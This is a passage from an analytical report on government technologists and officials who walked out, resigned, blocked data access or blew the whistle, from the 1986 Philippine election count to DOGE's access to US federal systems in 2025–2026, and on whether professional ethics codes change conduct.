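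The technicians also denied that anyone had ordered them to cheat. They said other people had changed the figures after the computers produced them. If so, the technicians could not have prevented the fraud by staying and refusing to cooperate, as a database administrator might have. They were dangerous to Marcos because they knew what the printouts showed and the public had good reason to believe them, since they worked on the government's own count and the most senior of them had been at the computer centre for ten years.

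Their printouts could not show who had won, because they covered about 5.5 million votes from an unfinished count and Aquino's lead was less than 1% of that. But a separate count by NAMFREL, a citizens' organisation whose volunteers reported results from polling stations, also had Aquino ahead. The government could dismiss NAMFREL's figures as incomplete or partisan and call the technicians saboteurs, but it was harder to explain why both sets of figures favoured Aquino. After the walkout, people had a reason to distrust the official result and could turn to NAMFREL's instead. The technicians insisted that they had not visited NAMFREL's headquarters, which mattered because the two accounts supported each other only if they were independent.

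The walkout probably contributed to the People Power Revolution, which removed Marcos later that month, by convincing more people that he was trying to steal the election. Rappler, drawing on a press release from the Comelec employees' union, credits the walkout with triggering the revolution, but this probably overstates the technicians' role. The crowds gathered from 22 February, after the defence minister and a senior general had turned against Marcos, and those defections threatened his hold on power more directly.

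### Stopping a service and discrediting a result

The British strikers had leverage only while they stayed away, and the government used that time to build substitutes. The technicians in Manila discredited the tally board by walking out and explaining why. Comelec could replace them, but new operators could not restore trust in the board. This may be why 35 technicians with no strike fund could embarrass a president, while a few thousand well-supported British strikers won half a percentage point.

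Discrediting a result is powerful only when the result depends on people believing it. Marcos needed Filipinos, his own army and foreign governments to accept that he had won. The director of the pensions agency doesn't need anyone to believe that stopping Dunn's pension is lawful, because an S9 in her record stops the money either way. If the administrator resigns and tells the press, the director may be embarrassed, but Dunn still needs somebody with the power to restore her payments.

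A court could order that, and it would want evidence from more than one source, as the public did in Manila. Dunn's bank statements would show that the payments had stopped, and the database log would show which user account had stopped them. The administrator's disclosure would help most if it led a court or an inspector to secure a copy of the log before anyone could alter it.

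## The resignation of 21 US Digital Service staff in February 2025

Twenty-one employees of the former US Digital Service (USDS) resigned together on 25 February 2025 in a letter to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Like the technicians in Manila, they left their jobs and told the public why. But they had no printouts as evidence, and DOGE could keep cutting contracts and staff whether or not the public believed their account.

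### Five weeks at USDS

President Trump's order of 20 January turned USDS into the US DOGE Service. Some staff were hopeful at first. Several of the seven current and former employees interviewed for Scripps News' *Inside DOGE’s ‘hostile takeover’ of the US Digital Service* had expected DOGE to end up in their office, since both groups wanted to bring private-sector engineers into government. On the night of the order, an email from an unfamiliar address told all staff to book a 15-minute interview for the next day. Some wondered whether it was a phishing attack.

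The interviewers wore White House visitor badges, and several would not give their names. One employee asked her interviewer whether he had a security clearance or was even a federal employee, and he replied that it was a one-way interview. According to Slodysko and Tau's *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (2025), the 21 later wrote that the interviewers had asked about political loyalty, tried to set colleagues against each other and shown little technical ability. A former employee gives a similar account in Washingtonian's *I’m Angry at Elon Musk* (2025), recalling that the first question was "What makes you exceptional?" and that interviewers asked some colleagues to name the worst people in the office. In WNYC Studios' *We the Builders*, a federal employee using the alias Milo also describes unnamed visitors who behaved like supervisors. Most of these people spoke anonymously,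 so some of the accounts may come from the same person.

The government was also offering federal employees a "deferred resignation", which would pay them through the end of September if they agreed to quit. According to Goldman, nearly all USDS staff came to a meeting with Stephanie Holmes, who had introduced herself as DOGE's personnel representative. When someone asked about future recruitment, she only encouraged people to take the offer.

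On the evening of Friday 14 February, DOGE fired about 40 USDS staff by email. One of those fired put the number at 44. USDS managers received no list and had to ask around to find out who had gone. Most of the 40 were designers, product managers, and personnel or contracting staff, according to Slodysko and Tau. The only engineer among them, Jonathan Kamens, had endorsed Kamala Harris on his blog and criticised Musk in chats with colleagues, and he believed DOGE fired him for it.

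About 65 staff remained, according to Slodysko and Tau. On 16 February, DOGE representatives began trying to integrate them into DOGE's work, according to the letter as reported in CBS News' *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign*. About a third of them quit nine days later.

### What the 21 refused to do

The signatories included USDS's head of IT and several engineers and product managers, according to *21 employees of department renamed DOGE resign* (Steakin, Faulders and Scott, 2025). All had held senior jobs at technology companies such as Google and Amazon. The letter gave no names, but a few people identified themselves. Naveen Eluthesen, a former Amazon and Twitter engineer, said his work at USDS had helped millions of people keep their health insurance. Anne Marshall, who directed data science and engineering at USDS, announced her resignation the same week.

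The 21 staff members wrote that they would not use their skills to "compromise core government systems", endanger Americans' sensitive data or dismantle critical public services. They also refused to "carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions". They were declining to take part in a whole programme, and their letter did not identify any instruction that one of them had refused.

One signatory, D.K., told NPR in GBH's *DOGE work could cross extreme ethical and legal lines, says former employee* (2025) that she first thought of leaving when DOGE fired her colleagues. She decided to go when it became clear that DOGE would ask the remaining staff to take a larger part in its activities, which she feared might mean crossing legal lines. She resigned before receiving an order that a lawyer could have examined. Some of what the 21 objected to, such as firing experienced colleagues, could also be damaging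 without being illegal. For both reasons, the case is weaker evidence about how technologists respond to an unlawful order.

The 21 resigned outright instead of taking the deferred resignation offer, under which they might have received about seven months' pay. A fired colleague told Washingtonian that nobody could judge whether the government would honour the offer. Still, people who only wanted to leave could have taken it, which is some reason to think the objection was sincere.

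On X, Musk called them "Dem political holdovers who refused to return to the office" and said they "would have been fired had they not resigned". The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, responded, "Don't let the door kick you on the way out", according to Michigan Public's *21 DOGE staffers resign, saying they won't help 'dismantle' public services* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025) quotes her deputy, Harrison Fields, as saying that career staff who did not align with the president or DOGE were "neither advised nor welcomed" to take part.

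D.K. rejected the charge of partisanship, noting that USDS had worked through Trump's first term with staff of differing politics. Musk's claim that he would have fired those who resigned anyway is doubtful, at least for the engineers. DOGE had just had the chance to fire engineers but dismissed only one, and current and former staff told Slodysko and Tau that Musk had tried to keep technical talent. The claim may still be true of anyone who really had refused to come into the office.

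### Builders and advisers

Published accounts give the signatories' jobs but not their system permissions. The way USDS worked suggests few of them controlled a core government system. It sent small teams to agencies with troubled projects, and the agencies owned the results. A former employee told Scripps News that the first team behind Direct File, a free tax-filing website, consisted entirely of USDS staff. But the public knew the site as a project of the tax agency, the IRS.

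According to Slodysko and Tau, USDS's power came from acting on behalf of the White House, and agency chief information officers had sometimes resented its staff as interlopers. The president could withdraw that power overnight, and he did so when he backed DOGE.

Some of the 21 probably had privileged access to particular systems during a project, because engineers usually need to be able to change a system they are building. The head of IT may well have administered USDS's own computers and accounts. Neither kind of access would have let them keep DOGE out of another agency's payment or personnel database. Other officials controlled access to such databases, and some of them left the government rather than grant it.

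DOGE had also brought its own engineers. Itir Cole, a USDS technologist who resigned the same week as the 21, told Scripps News that DOGE's people worked separately while the existing staff continued their previous work. One former colleague thought DOGE had wanted USDS only as a "vessel", for its email addresses and its closeness to the White House. If so, DOGE's most disputed work hardly relied on the labour that the 21 withdrew.

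### What the resignation cost

The published accounts do not identify any DOGE operation that stopped or slowed because the 21 staff resigned. Slodysko and Tau called the resignation a temporary setback for Musk, and even that may overstate its effect on DOGE.

The loss of staff mainly affected USDS's existing projects. On the day of the letter, a person familiar with the unit told Nextgov/FCW that its older projects were still running but that losing staff would stop or harm them. A government employee said in Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025) that, by the summer, agencies that had been working with USDS before Trump took office were struggling to staff those projects. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of USDS, predicted that the government would rely more on contractors and become less able to hold them to account.

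It is hard to find a project that ended because these 21 people left. Disease tracking is a possible example. Cole had worked on software that public health officials use to investigate outbreaks, and she told Scripps News in the spring that productivity was at a standstill. Defense One (2026) later reported that the loss of technology employees had stalled the overhaul of a system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis. But according to Cole, the government fired nearly all of her team on the day she resigned. The government had a net loss of 17,228 technology employees in 2025, and the 21 were about 0.1% of that number. The administration chose to end Direct File, according to FedScoop's *Direct File died under Trump*, so that project is not an example either.

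DOGE was shrinking USDS in several other ways at the same time. One employee arrived at a meeting to find half the people missing because DOGE had cancelled the contract they worked under. The effect of the resignation cannot be separated from the effects of these other cuts, because there is no version of USDS that lost the other staff and contractors but kept the 21. One case also cannot establish how often technologists refuse. The public knows about the 21 because they wanted their resignation known, but an engineer who quietly declined a task that month may have left no trace.

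### Those who stayed

Published headcounts for USDS conflict, probably because they don't all count the same people. The highest is the 230 people USDS reported before the change of government, according to GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026). Later figures include one from a LinkedIn post cited in Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026) and an official's estimate in FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026).

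| Date | People at USDS | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 230 | GAO |
| January 2025 | More than 160 | Scripps News |
| Just before the letter | About 65 | Slodysko and Tau |
| 14 March 2025 | 79 | Scripps News |
| July 2025 | About 25, by one person's estimate | Nextgov/FCW |
| January 2026 | About 70 | Nextgov/FCW |
| April 2026 | About 90 | FedScoop |

If 65 staff remained before the letter, the 21 resignations should have left 44. But Scripps News counted 79 on 14 March, 17 days after the letter. By that count, those who resigned were closer to a fifth than a third of the staff before the letter.

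The unit recovered in size by hiring, but few of those who stayed in February 2025 seem to have lasted the year. GAO identified 127 people who had worked at USDS as digital services experts or consultants since Trump's inauguration, and only 20 still held those jobs by mid-January 2026. GAO doesn't separate old staff from new recruits, so some of those 20 may be recruits. One man who had been at USDS since 2020 told Goldman in the week of the letter that he would resign as soon as he finished a project, which he was working on alone because DOGE had fired the rest of his team.

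Those who stayed may have avoided the work the 21 feared. In July 2025 the old USDS and DOGE's temporary organisation still did not really work together, according to a person familiar with both. Nextgov/FCW reported in January 2026 that USDS had largely continued with the same sort of technology projects, although a former engineer said it was "a different organization". Losing so many people at once may have discouraged DOGE from making the rest do its work, or DOGE may never have needed them much.

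### What the signatories did next

The letter was anonymous, so only the signatories who came forward can be traced individually. D.K. gave her interview under her initials because she feared retaliation. Eluthesen explained his reasons on LinkedIn under his own name.

Former USDS staff had also started We the Builders, a group that publishes anonymous accounts by federal employees and a timeline of DOGE's work. It began the day after the firings of 14 February, before the resignation. Its leader, Kate Green, had left USDS in the autumn of 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet the former feds organizing against purported DOGE ‘destroyers’* (2025). Green told WNYC Studios that state governments, including Maryland's, were trying to recruit people like her former colleagues, and that she respected those who intended to stay at USDS.

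### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of this choice. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained most effectively, are often the first to go. But the possibility of exit also gives a complaint some force, since a manager who ignores it may lose the person making it. Resigning in protest combines the two, because the person leaves and continues to object from outside.

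The case for staying is that an organisation needs insiders who will notice wrongdoing. Suppose that 30 of the 65 remaining staff, an invented figure, would have reported an improper task, and that all 21 signatories were among them. If DOGE chose three people at random for the task, the chance of including at least one objector would be 1 − (35 × 34 × 33)/(65 × 64 × 63), or about 85%. After the resignation, only nine objectors would be left among 44 staff, and the chance would fall to about 51%. DOGE would still have the same 35 willing people. The 21 could have withheld just as much labour by staying and refusing, and they would have been there to see what happened next.

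DOGE was unlikely to assign sensitive work at random, however. It had interviewed all the staff and asked about their loyalties, so it could have given that work to people it trusted and left the objectors working on websites. Staff who stayed to object would also have needed someone to complain to, and USDS barely had a leader. Its acting administrator left on 6 February, and the White House did not name Amy Gleason as his successor until the day the 21 resigned. Threatening to leave would have been useless too, since DOGE was already urging everyone to go.

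Another reason D.K. resigned was that her presence would help to legitimise DOGE. USDS had a good reputation with the agencies it served, and they might have trusted DOGE more if it had come with engineers they knew. When the engineers resigned, DOGE lost the benefit of that reputation as well as their skills.

The 21 probably gave up little power to obstruct DOGE by leaving, and they drew far more attention to their objections than an internal complaint would have. A database administrator whose approval the software requires would give up much more power by resigning.

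The 21 could have made their resignation more useful by being more specific. They accused DOGE of "mishandling sensitive data, and breaking critical systems", but the published extracts from their letter don't identify a system or a date. When NPR asked D.K. for an example, she spoke in general terms about access to Social Security data. A court or a congressional committee would have needed to know which account opened which records, and when. A signatory who knew of such an incident could have reported it and resigned the next day.

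## Officials who refused access or reported misuse in 2025 and 2026

Most of the 21 USDS staff probably couldn't have kept DOGE out of another agency's payment or personnel system. As the top career official at the US Treasury, which makes most federal payments, David Lebryk could keep DOGE out of its payment system, at least for a while. Technology officials at the Interior Department had similar power over a payroll system that dozens of agencies share. They refused DOGE access, but DOGE soon got it. Daniel Berulis at the National Labor Relations Board and Charles Borges at the Social Security Administration reported what they believed was misuse. Their reports came too late to prevent it but gave investigators dates and documents to check.

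### Refusals at the Treasury and the Interior Department

Lebryk's dispute began when members of President Trump's transition team asked for payment data. Two Democratic senators, Warren and Wyden (2026), cite press reports that he resisted and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a key role in pushing him out. DOGE got access to the payment systems on 31 January 2025. If the first request came before the inauguration on 20 January, as the words "transition team" suggest, Lebryk's resistance lasted at least 11 days. The senators don't give his reasons, so the case can't show whether a legal objection delays access longer than a security objection. Auditors later confirmed the access and criticised how the Treasury had controlled it.

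Two other refusals that winter ended the same way. The administration put two security chiefs at the foreign aid agency USAID on leave after they refused to give DOGE classified material. DOGE had the material by 1 February, according to the Associated Press (2025). Michelle King, the acting head of Social Security, resigned in February after refusing to hand over sensitive records, and DOGE could reportedly read the agency's data by March.

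The Interior Department runs the Federal Personnel and Payroll System. In March 2025, DOGE workers asked for administrative access to it, which would let them change a federal worker's employment status without oversight. They tried for about two weeks to get it, according to *DOGE accesses federal payroll system over objections of career staff* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in West Hawaii Today. They got access on 29 March, then put two of the IT officials who had resisted on leave and under investigation.

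Nextgov/FCW's *Interior fires senior leaders after fight over DOGE access* (2025) names four objectors: chief information officer Darren Ash, chief information security officer Stan Lowe, department lawyer Tony Irish and human resources director Julie Bednar. Ash and others warned of risks to privacy, cybersecurity and the system's integrity. Two members of Congress, Trahan and Huffman, later wrote that officials had also raised possible violations of the Privacy Act, which can carry criminal penalties.

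Career staff described the dangers in a memo and asked the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, to sign it. A database administrator in Margaret Dunn's agency would be doing much the same by asking the director for written approval. The memo made it harder for Burgum to say later that nobody had warned him, but it also gave him a way to accept the risk. He granted access to at least three DOGE officials over the objections, according to House Natural Resources Democrats' *Huffman, Trahan Demand Answers on DOGE’s Unchecked Access to Sensitive DOI Data*. Burgum had no authority to accept a violation of the Privacy Act, but staff would have needed someone outside the department to rule on that, and two weeks may have been too short to get a ruling.

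Two anonymous sources told Nextgov/FCW in April that Interior had fired all four. That may have been premature for Irish, who was still contesting his removal on 15 April (Streater, 2025, *Interior official who resisted DOGE fights potential firing*). Interior declined to comment. Several of Ash's deputies took the deferred resignation offer, which left only two of the nine leadership posts in his office permanently filled. In May the department gave Ash's job to a former SpaceX employee (Nextgov/FCW, 2025, *SpaceX alum tapped as Interior CIO*).

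Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE and other day 1 Trump appointees head for the exits* (2025) reported that the DOGE associates who had pushed for the access were also leaving Interior by August, about four months after they got into the payroll system. The objectors might have outlasted the associates if they could have held out until then, but the associates had the power to remove them.

### Berulis and the labor board

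Daniel Berulis worked in IT at the National Labor Relations Board, an independent agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices and runs union elections. In a disclosure to Congress on 14 April 2025, he alleged that DOGE team members had arrived in March, unlawfully entered the board's case management systems and allowed possible foreign actors to take data. He supplied forensic data and records of conversations with colleagues, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025).

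The board's acting press secretary, Tim Bearese, told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access. He said the board had investigated Berulis's concerns and "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred".

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), published a year later, neither confirms nor contradicts Berulis's account, though it seemed to support the board's position. GAO found no evidence that the two DOGE staff assigned to the board had entered its systems between 16 April and 25 July 2025. That period begins two days after Berulis's disclosure, so it includes none of the events he described. GAO left out the earlier weeks to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. Berulis's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid told Nextgov/FCW, in an article carried by Government Executive (2026), that the report therefore could not address his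 account, which covers February to early April.

GAO's finding is fairly strong for the months it covers. Board officials said the two DOGE staff never collected their laptops, and GAO found no sign-ins in the logs of the network accounts they would have needed. The board deleted their accounts on individual systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. The network logs survived, so Wired's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) goes too far in treating this as the loss of the records of what DOGE had accessed. The deleted accounts also belonged to staff who joined in mid-April, so they are unlikely to have revealed much about March.

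The deletion did prevent anyone from checking how much power the board had given the two. According to the board's paperwork, one of them could both submit and approve changes to people's pay and employment, which defeats separation of duties. Those permissions were in the same Interior payroll system that DOGE had entered in March. DOGE may have had little need for the board's accounts if it could already reach the payroll records through Interior, though nobody from DOGE told the board why its staff never turned up.

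The board's officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on 15 April, the day NPR published its story. This fits Bearese's denial, but both statements come from the agency that Berulis accused. The inspector general could provide an independent answer. That office had opened an investigation by May 2025, according to WBHM's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting*. Wired reported in July 2026 that the investigation was still open.

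Berulis also received a threatening note from an unknown sender. Wired reported that days after filing his complaint, he found that someone had cut the brakes on his car.

### Borges and the Social Security database

Charles Borges, a Navy veteran and career civil servant, became chief data officer of the Social Security Administration in January 2025. He was responsible for the safety of the agency's data, but other people ran the systems, and he learned largely from them about the events he reported. On 26 August, his lawyers sent the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) to four congressional committees and the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates federal employees' disclosures.

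Unions sued to keep DOGE out of Social Security records, and on 20 March 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred its access to personal information. Staff who ran the agency's data warehouse removed DOGE's access on Friday 21 March. That evening, according to the disclosure, senior career officials with administrator privileges were told to restore it for two DOGE employees. They granted 42 access profiles, giving the two more access than they had before the order. On Monday the agency's information security office revoked the profiles that lacked the required request forms.

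If this account is right, the administrators were in an unusually strong position to refuse. They had the permissions, a judge had already ruled on the legal question, and they would have had to hold out only for a weekend. The disclosure doesn't say who gave the instructions or whether anyone objected.

The Numident is a database of everyone who has applied for a Social Security number, and it includes their parents' names, place of birth and citizenship. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on DOGE's access to Social Security data. Four days later John Solly, a DOGE-affiliated employee, asked for a cloud environment to hold Numident data, and the request soon expanded to include full administrative control of that environment.

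Career staff tried to slow this down through the normal procedure. On 12 June one of them sent the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, a form that rated the request high-risk. It warned that unauthorised access to the Numident would have a "catastrophic impact" on beneficiaries, and recommended that the project not use real data. Staff then separated the request into two decisions, one on administrative control and one on moving the data. DOGE got control of the environment on 24 June, but officials held back the data until they understood how they would monitor it. The next day they asked Michael Russo, a DOGE-aligned former chief information officer, to decide on the transfer, and he approved it.

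The career staff had gained 15 days by 15 July, when Moghaddassi, who had come to the agency with DOGE, gave the project a provisional authorisation to operate. He wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and stated, "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation".

Borges raised his concerns internally on 6 August and spent the following days asking colleagues for information. Some sent him the approvals. He learned that the agency's lawyers had advised employees not to answer him. He went to Congress less than three weeks after first raising the matter and later left the agency.

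The Social Security commissioner, Frank Bisignano (2025), rejected the allegation in a letter to the Senate Finance Committee. He wrote that nobody had accessed or shared Numident data "in any unauthorized fashion", that the data was stored on a secured and monitored server, and that the agency had never moved the database to a private cloud.

Some of Bisignano's account is compatible with what Borges reported. Borges complained about a transfer that senior officials had authorised, so the absence of unauthorised access does little to answer his complaint. The risk form described a "virtual private cloud", a walled-off section of the agency's Amazon cloud, which Bisignano may not have counted as a private cloud. But the two men disagree about monitoring. Borges had heard that nobody outside the former DOGE group could see what code was running on the data, while Bisignano wrote that the agency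 watched the server continuously. The access logs might settle this, but no one has published them.

### The January 2026 court filing

On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what the government had told the court in the unions' case. In March 2025 Social Security had sworn that it had revoked DOGE's access to personal information as of 24 March. The government now said that a DOGE team member had searched the Numident on the morning of 24 March, last at about 9:30, and that access had ended around noon. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the unions, sent the correction to the appeals court on 21 January.

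The agency had also given DOGE staff new access after the court order. From 26 March to 2 April, one employee could open ten sets of personal data but never used them. Another had a call-centre profile from 9 April to 11 June, and the agency doesn't know whether that person looked at anyone's information.

Other admissions were unrelated to the order. DOGE staff had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service the agency had not approved, and the agency could not find out exactly what they had shared. One staff member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states. Bisignano (2026) later told the Finance Committee that an exhaustive search had found no evidence that the group received any data. He blamed the agency's previous leadership.

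Borges's lawyer, Debra Katz, said the agency had admitted "what Mr. Borges has said all along", according to The Washington Post's *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026). This is partly true. Borges had reported that DOGE staff had access over the weekend of 21 March, and the government admitted that searches took place the following Monday morning. Garcia (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, linked the two in a letter to Bisignano. But the government did not explain how the employee still had access or mention the 42 profiles.

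The government said nothing about the Numident copy, which was Borges's most serious allegation. *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*, a November 2026 newsletter from the watchdog group American Oversight, says the filing "seemingly" confirms the allegation, but the filing covers only March to June 2025 and doesn't mention the cloud project. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Social Security Handling Called Risky in Democrats' Report* says Senate Democrats had also heard about the upload from an unnamed whistleblower. This would help corroborate the allegation if the whistleblower was neither Borges nor someone who had heard it from him.

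### Delay and evidence

| Who objected | Form of refusal | Delay to access | What happened to them | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Lebryk, Treasury | Blocking, then exit | Probably at least 11 days | Left under pressure | His reasons |
| Four Interior officials | Blocking | About two weeks | Put on leave or reportedly fired | Whether the access broke the Privacy Act |
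| Daniel Berulis, labor board | Reporting | None known | Received a threat | Whether DOGE entered the systems in March 2025 |
| Charles Borges, Social Security | Reporting | None known | Left the agency | Whether the Numident copy was monitored |

Officials who blocked access delayed it by between one and a few weeks, but none of them prevented it. Their superiors could remove them and approve access themselves, or find someone else who would. A two-week delay is long enough to get an emergency court order if someone outside the agency knows what is happening. The unions got their order 27 days after they sued. But the career staff who delayed the Numident transfer for 15 days did so through internal emails and forms, and Congress learned of the transfer two months after Russo had approved it.

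Those forms were more useful as evidence than as an obstacle. The employee who wrote "catastrophic impact" did not stop the project, but Borges could attach the assessment to his disclosure. Lawyers in a separate lawsuit over DOGE's access to data filed that disclosure as an exhibit in December 2025. A written objection also makes it harder for a superior to claim ignorance. An administrator who refuses only in conversation may gain the same two weeks but leave no written record for a court.

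Courts and Congress have been slow to use such evidence. The appeals court heard the unions' case on 11 September 2025, about two weeks after Borges's disclosure, but the government didn't correct its sworn statements until four months later. It said that records Social Security obtained from October onwards had revealed the errors. Borges's disclosure may have prompted the agency to look harder, but the government did not credit him.

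After the correction, the unions asked for permission to demand documents and testimony (Democracy Forward, *Motion for Discovery*, 2026). The Finance Committee's Republican chairman joined its senior Democrat in a letter questioning the agency (Crapo and Wyden, 2026). This was notable because most earlier demands had come from Democrats, who couldn't issue subpoenas on their own. Even so, a Justice Department official told The Washington Post in January that the department was not investigating DOGE. In July two Democratic senators complained that Social Security's answers had been "either unresponsive or later disproved" (Bracken, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*, 2026).

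Reports can also encourage other reports. In March 2026 Social Security's inspector general told Congress about an anonymous complaint that a former DOGE engineer had taken Social Security data away on a flash drive. The agency disputed the allegation, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that in June a former senior official alleged that the administration had discussed listing millions of living people as dead to push immigrants to leave. The idea was plausible because the agency had already listed thousands of migrants as dead in April 2025, according to a New York Times report cited by Borges's lawyers. The agency had worked from a list of 6,300 people that Moghaddassi supplied, which included a 13-year-old. The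 director wants to do something similar to Dunn, with a false suspension instead of a false death.

### Refusals and compliance that leave no record

These cases became public because somebody lost a job, filed a complaint or talked to a reporter. When an administrator quietly creates an account as requested, nobody has a reason to report it. The officials who restored DOGE's access on 21 March would probably have remained unknown if Borges had not described what they did. Quiet refusals that succeed are just as hard to detect. If an engineer tells a DOGE employee that a request needs three more signatures and the employee never comes back, there may be no dispute to report.

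The known cases could make refusal look more common and less effective than it is if compliance and successful refusals go unreported. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials receive 100 improper requests. They quietly comply with 70. They refuse 20, and the person asking gives up. They refuse the other ten but lose their jobs, and the access goes through. If newspapers report only the last ten, readers will conclude that officials usually refuse and that refusing never works, even though officials complied with most requests and two-thirds of the refusals succeeded.

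Even a documented case can be hard to classify. At the labor board, staff never completed five of the seven kinds of access that DOGE requested, but DOGE's staff didn't collect their laptops, so the incomplete access isn't clear evidence of successful resistance. The publicity around Berulis's disclosure may have deterred DOGE's staff, or they may have been busy elsewhere.

Auditors have not been able to fill many of these gaps. The Washington Post's *Agencies won’t hand over records for investigation into how DOGE accessed data* describes agencies resisting GAO's requests for records. For its September 2026 review, GAO asked six agencies which systems DOGE staff could enter, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer. GAO therefore could not learn from either agency whether an administrator there had refused an improper request or carried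 one out.

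## Professional codes and whether they change conduct

The Social Security officials who restored DOGE's access on 21 March 2025 had no professional licence to lose, because administering a database does not require one. They had sworn an oath on joining the government, and two voluntary codes describe how people in their field should behave. The oath and both codes give an administrator grounds for refusing to stop Margaret Dunn's pension, but there is much less evidence that they change what people do.

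### Two codes and an oath

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the world's largest society of computing professionals. Its current code treats the public good as the paramount consideration (ACM, 2018). USENIX, another computing association, and the League of Professional System Administrators (LOPSA) co-signed a much shorter code in 2006. Federal civil servants and military officers swear the oath in the U.S. Code's *Oath of office* (2024).

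| Subject | ACM code | USENIX and LOPSA code | Federal oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Obey it unless there is a compelling ethical reason not to | Learn the relevant laws and teach them to others | Support and defend the Constitution |
| Privacy | Use personal data only for legitimate ends, and get consent for a new purpose | Open private information only when technical duties require it | Nothing specific |
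| Harm | Avoid it, report risks, and consider whistleblowing if leaders don't act | Decide with the public's safety, privacy and well-being in mind | Nothing specific |
| Obedience | Follow the employer's policies, with the same exception as for law | Support the system's purpose to the organisation | Faithfully discharge the duties of the office |

Dunn's case is easy under all three, because stopping her pension is unlawful, harms her and serves no purpose of the agency. Falsifying data also violates the ACM code, and an S9 with no lawful reason comes close to a false record. The oath contains no promise to obey the president or any other superior, and the 21 USDS staff appealed to it when they resigned. But if the agency were American, the director would have sworn the same oath, and he could argue that an administrator's duties include following his instructions.

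The texts conflict more over lawful orders. Suppose a new law lets the agency share pensioners' addresses with the immigration service, and the director tells an administrator to build the link. The pensioners gave their addresses to receive letters and never agreed to another use. The ACM principle on privacy counts against building the link, but the principle on rules supports it unless the administrator has a "compelling" ethical reason to refuse, a term the code does not define. The oath more clearly supports building it, since carrying out a valid law is part of her job. Two conscientious administrators could therefore read all three texts and reach opposite decisions about whether to build the link.

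Reporting an unlawful order can still put an administrator's duties in conflict. The ACM code allows professionals to disclose confidential material that is evidence of lawbreaking, but only to appropriate authorities. The USENIX code has no such exception. Under it, administrators promise to keep any information they can access confidential and to disclose unexamined dangers promptly. If Dunn's administrator gives an inspector the log of changes to her record, the administrator keeps the promise to disclose dangers but arguably breaks the promise of confidentiality.

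She might also want to search the director's email for his motive. The ACM code permits unauthorised access if she has a compelling belief that it serves the public good, whereas the USENIX code forbids it unless her technical duties require it. The stricter rule has some merit. LOPSA's *Sys Admin Access to Information and the Code of Ethics* describes a training course in which almost every reason people found for opening private information came down to expediency.

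### Codes without a licence

ACM meant its code to put computing workers on a par with doctors and lawyers, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). But doctors and lawyers can lose their licence to practise, while an administrator who breaks the ACM code risks only her membership of ACM, which is voluntary. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, call enforcement of the code weak. In a 2018 experiment, only 39 of 105 professional developers already knew that ACM had a code of ethics.

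Employers have much more power over administrators. Jisc, which runs the network linking British universities, warns in its *Suggested Charter for System Administrators* that an employer will probably treat misuse of privileges as gross misconduct. This warning may stop an administrator from prying into Dunn's record on her own initiative, but it doesn't help when the employer gives the improper order.

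A licence requirement would also affect the director's options. If unlawfully stopping a pension could end an administrator's career, any replacement would face the same risk, including a loyal newcomer, who would need a licence too. Licensing still wouldn't guarantee a refusal. A licensing board usually acts after the harm, if it hears of it at all, and a government that controlled the board could use it against people who refused.

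Even without sanctions, a code can give people the words to refuse a request. ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* is partly meant to define what is improper to ask of an engineer. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* quotes a young programmer's reaction to the 2018 code: "Now I know what to tell my boss".

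### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest learned that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions on a programmers' forum, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

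The code made no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official inspections and cut the cars' pollution only during them. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not seen it.

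This result is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. An experiment with groups of that size would usually miss a real difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared one ethical prompt with another. And the participants were describing what they would do in an imaginary job, so they did not risk losing a real one. McNamara and colleagues also cite six studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

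Knowing how a similar decision turned out may influence people more than a general principle does. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories they recognised, and none of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. However, students who follow the news may differ in other ways too.

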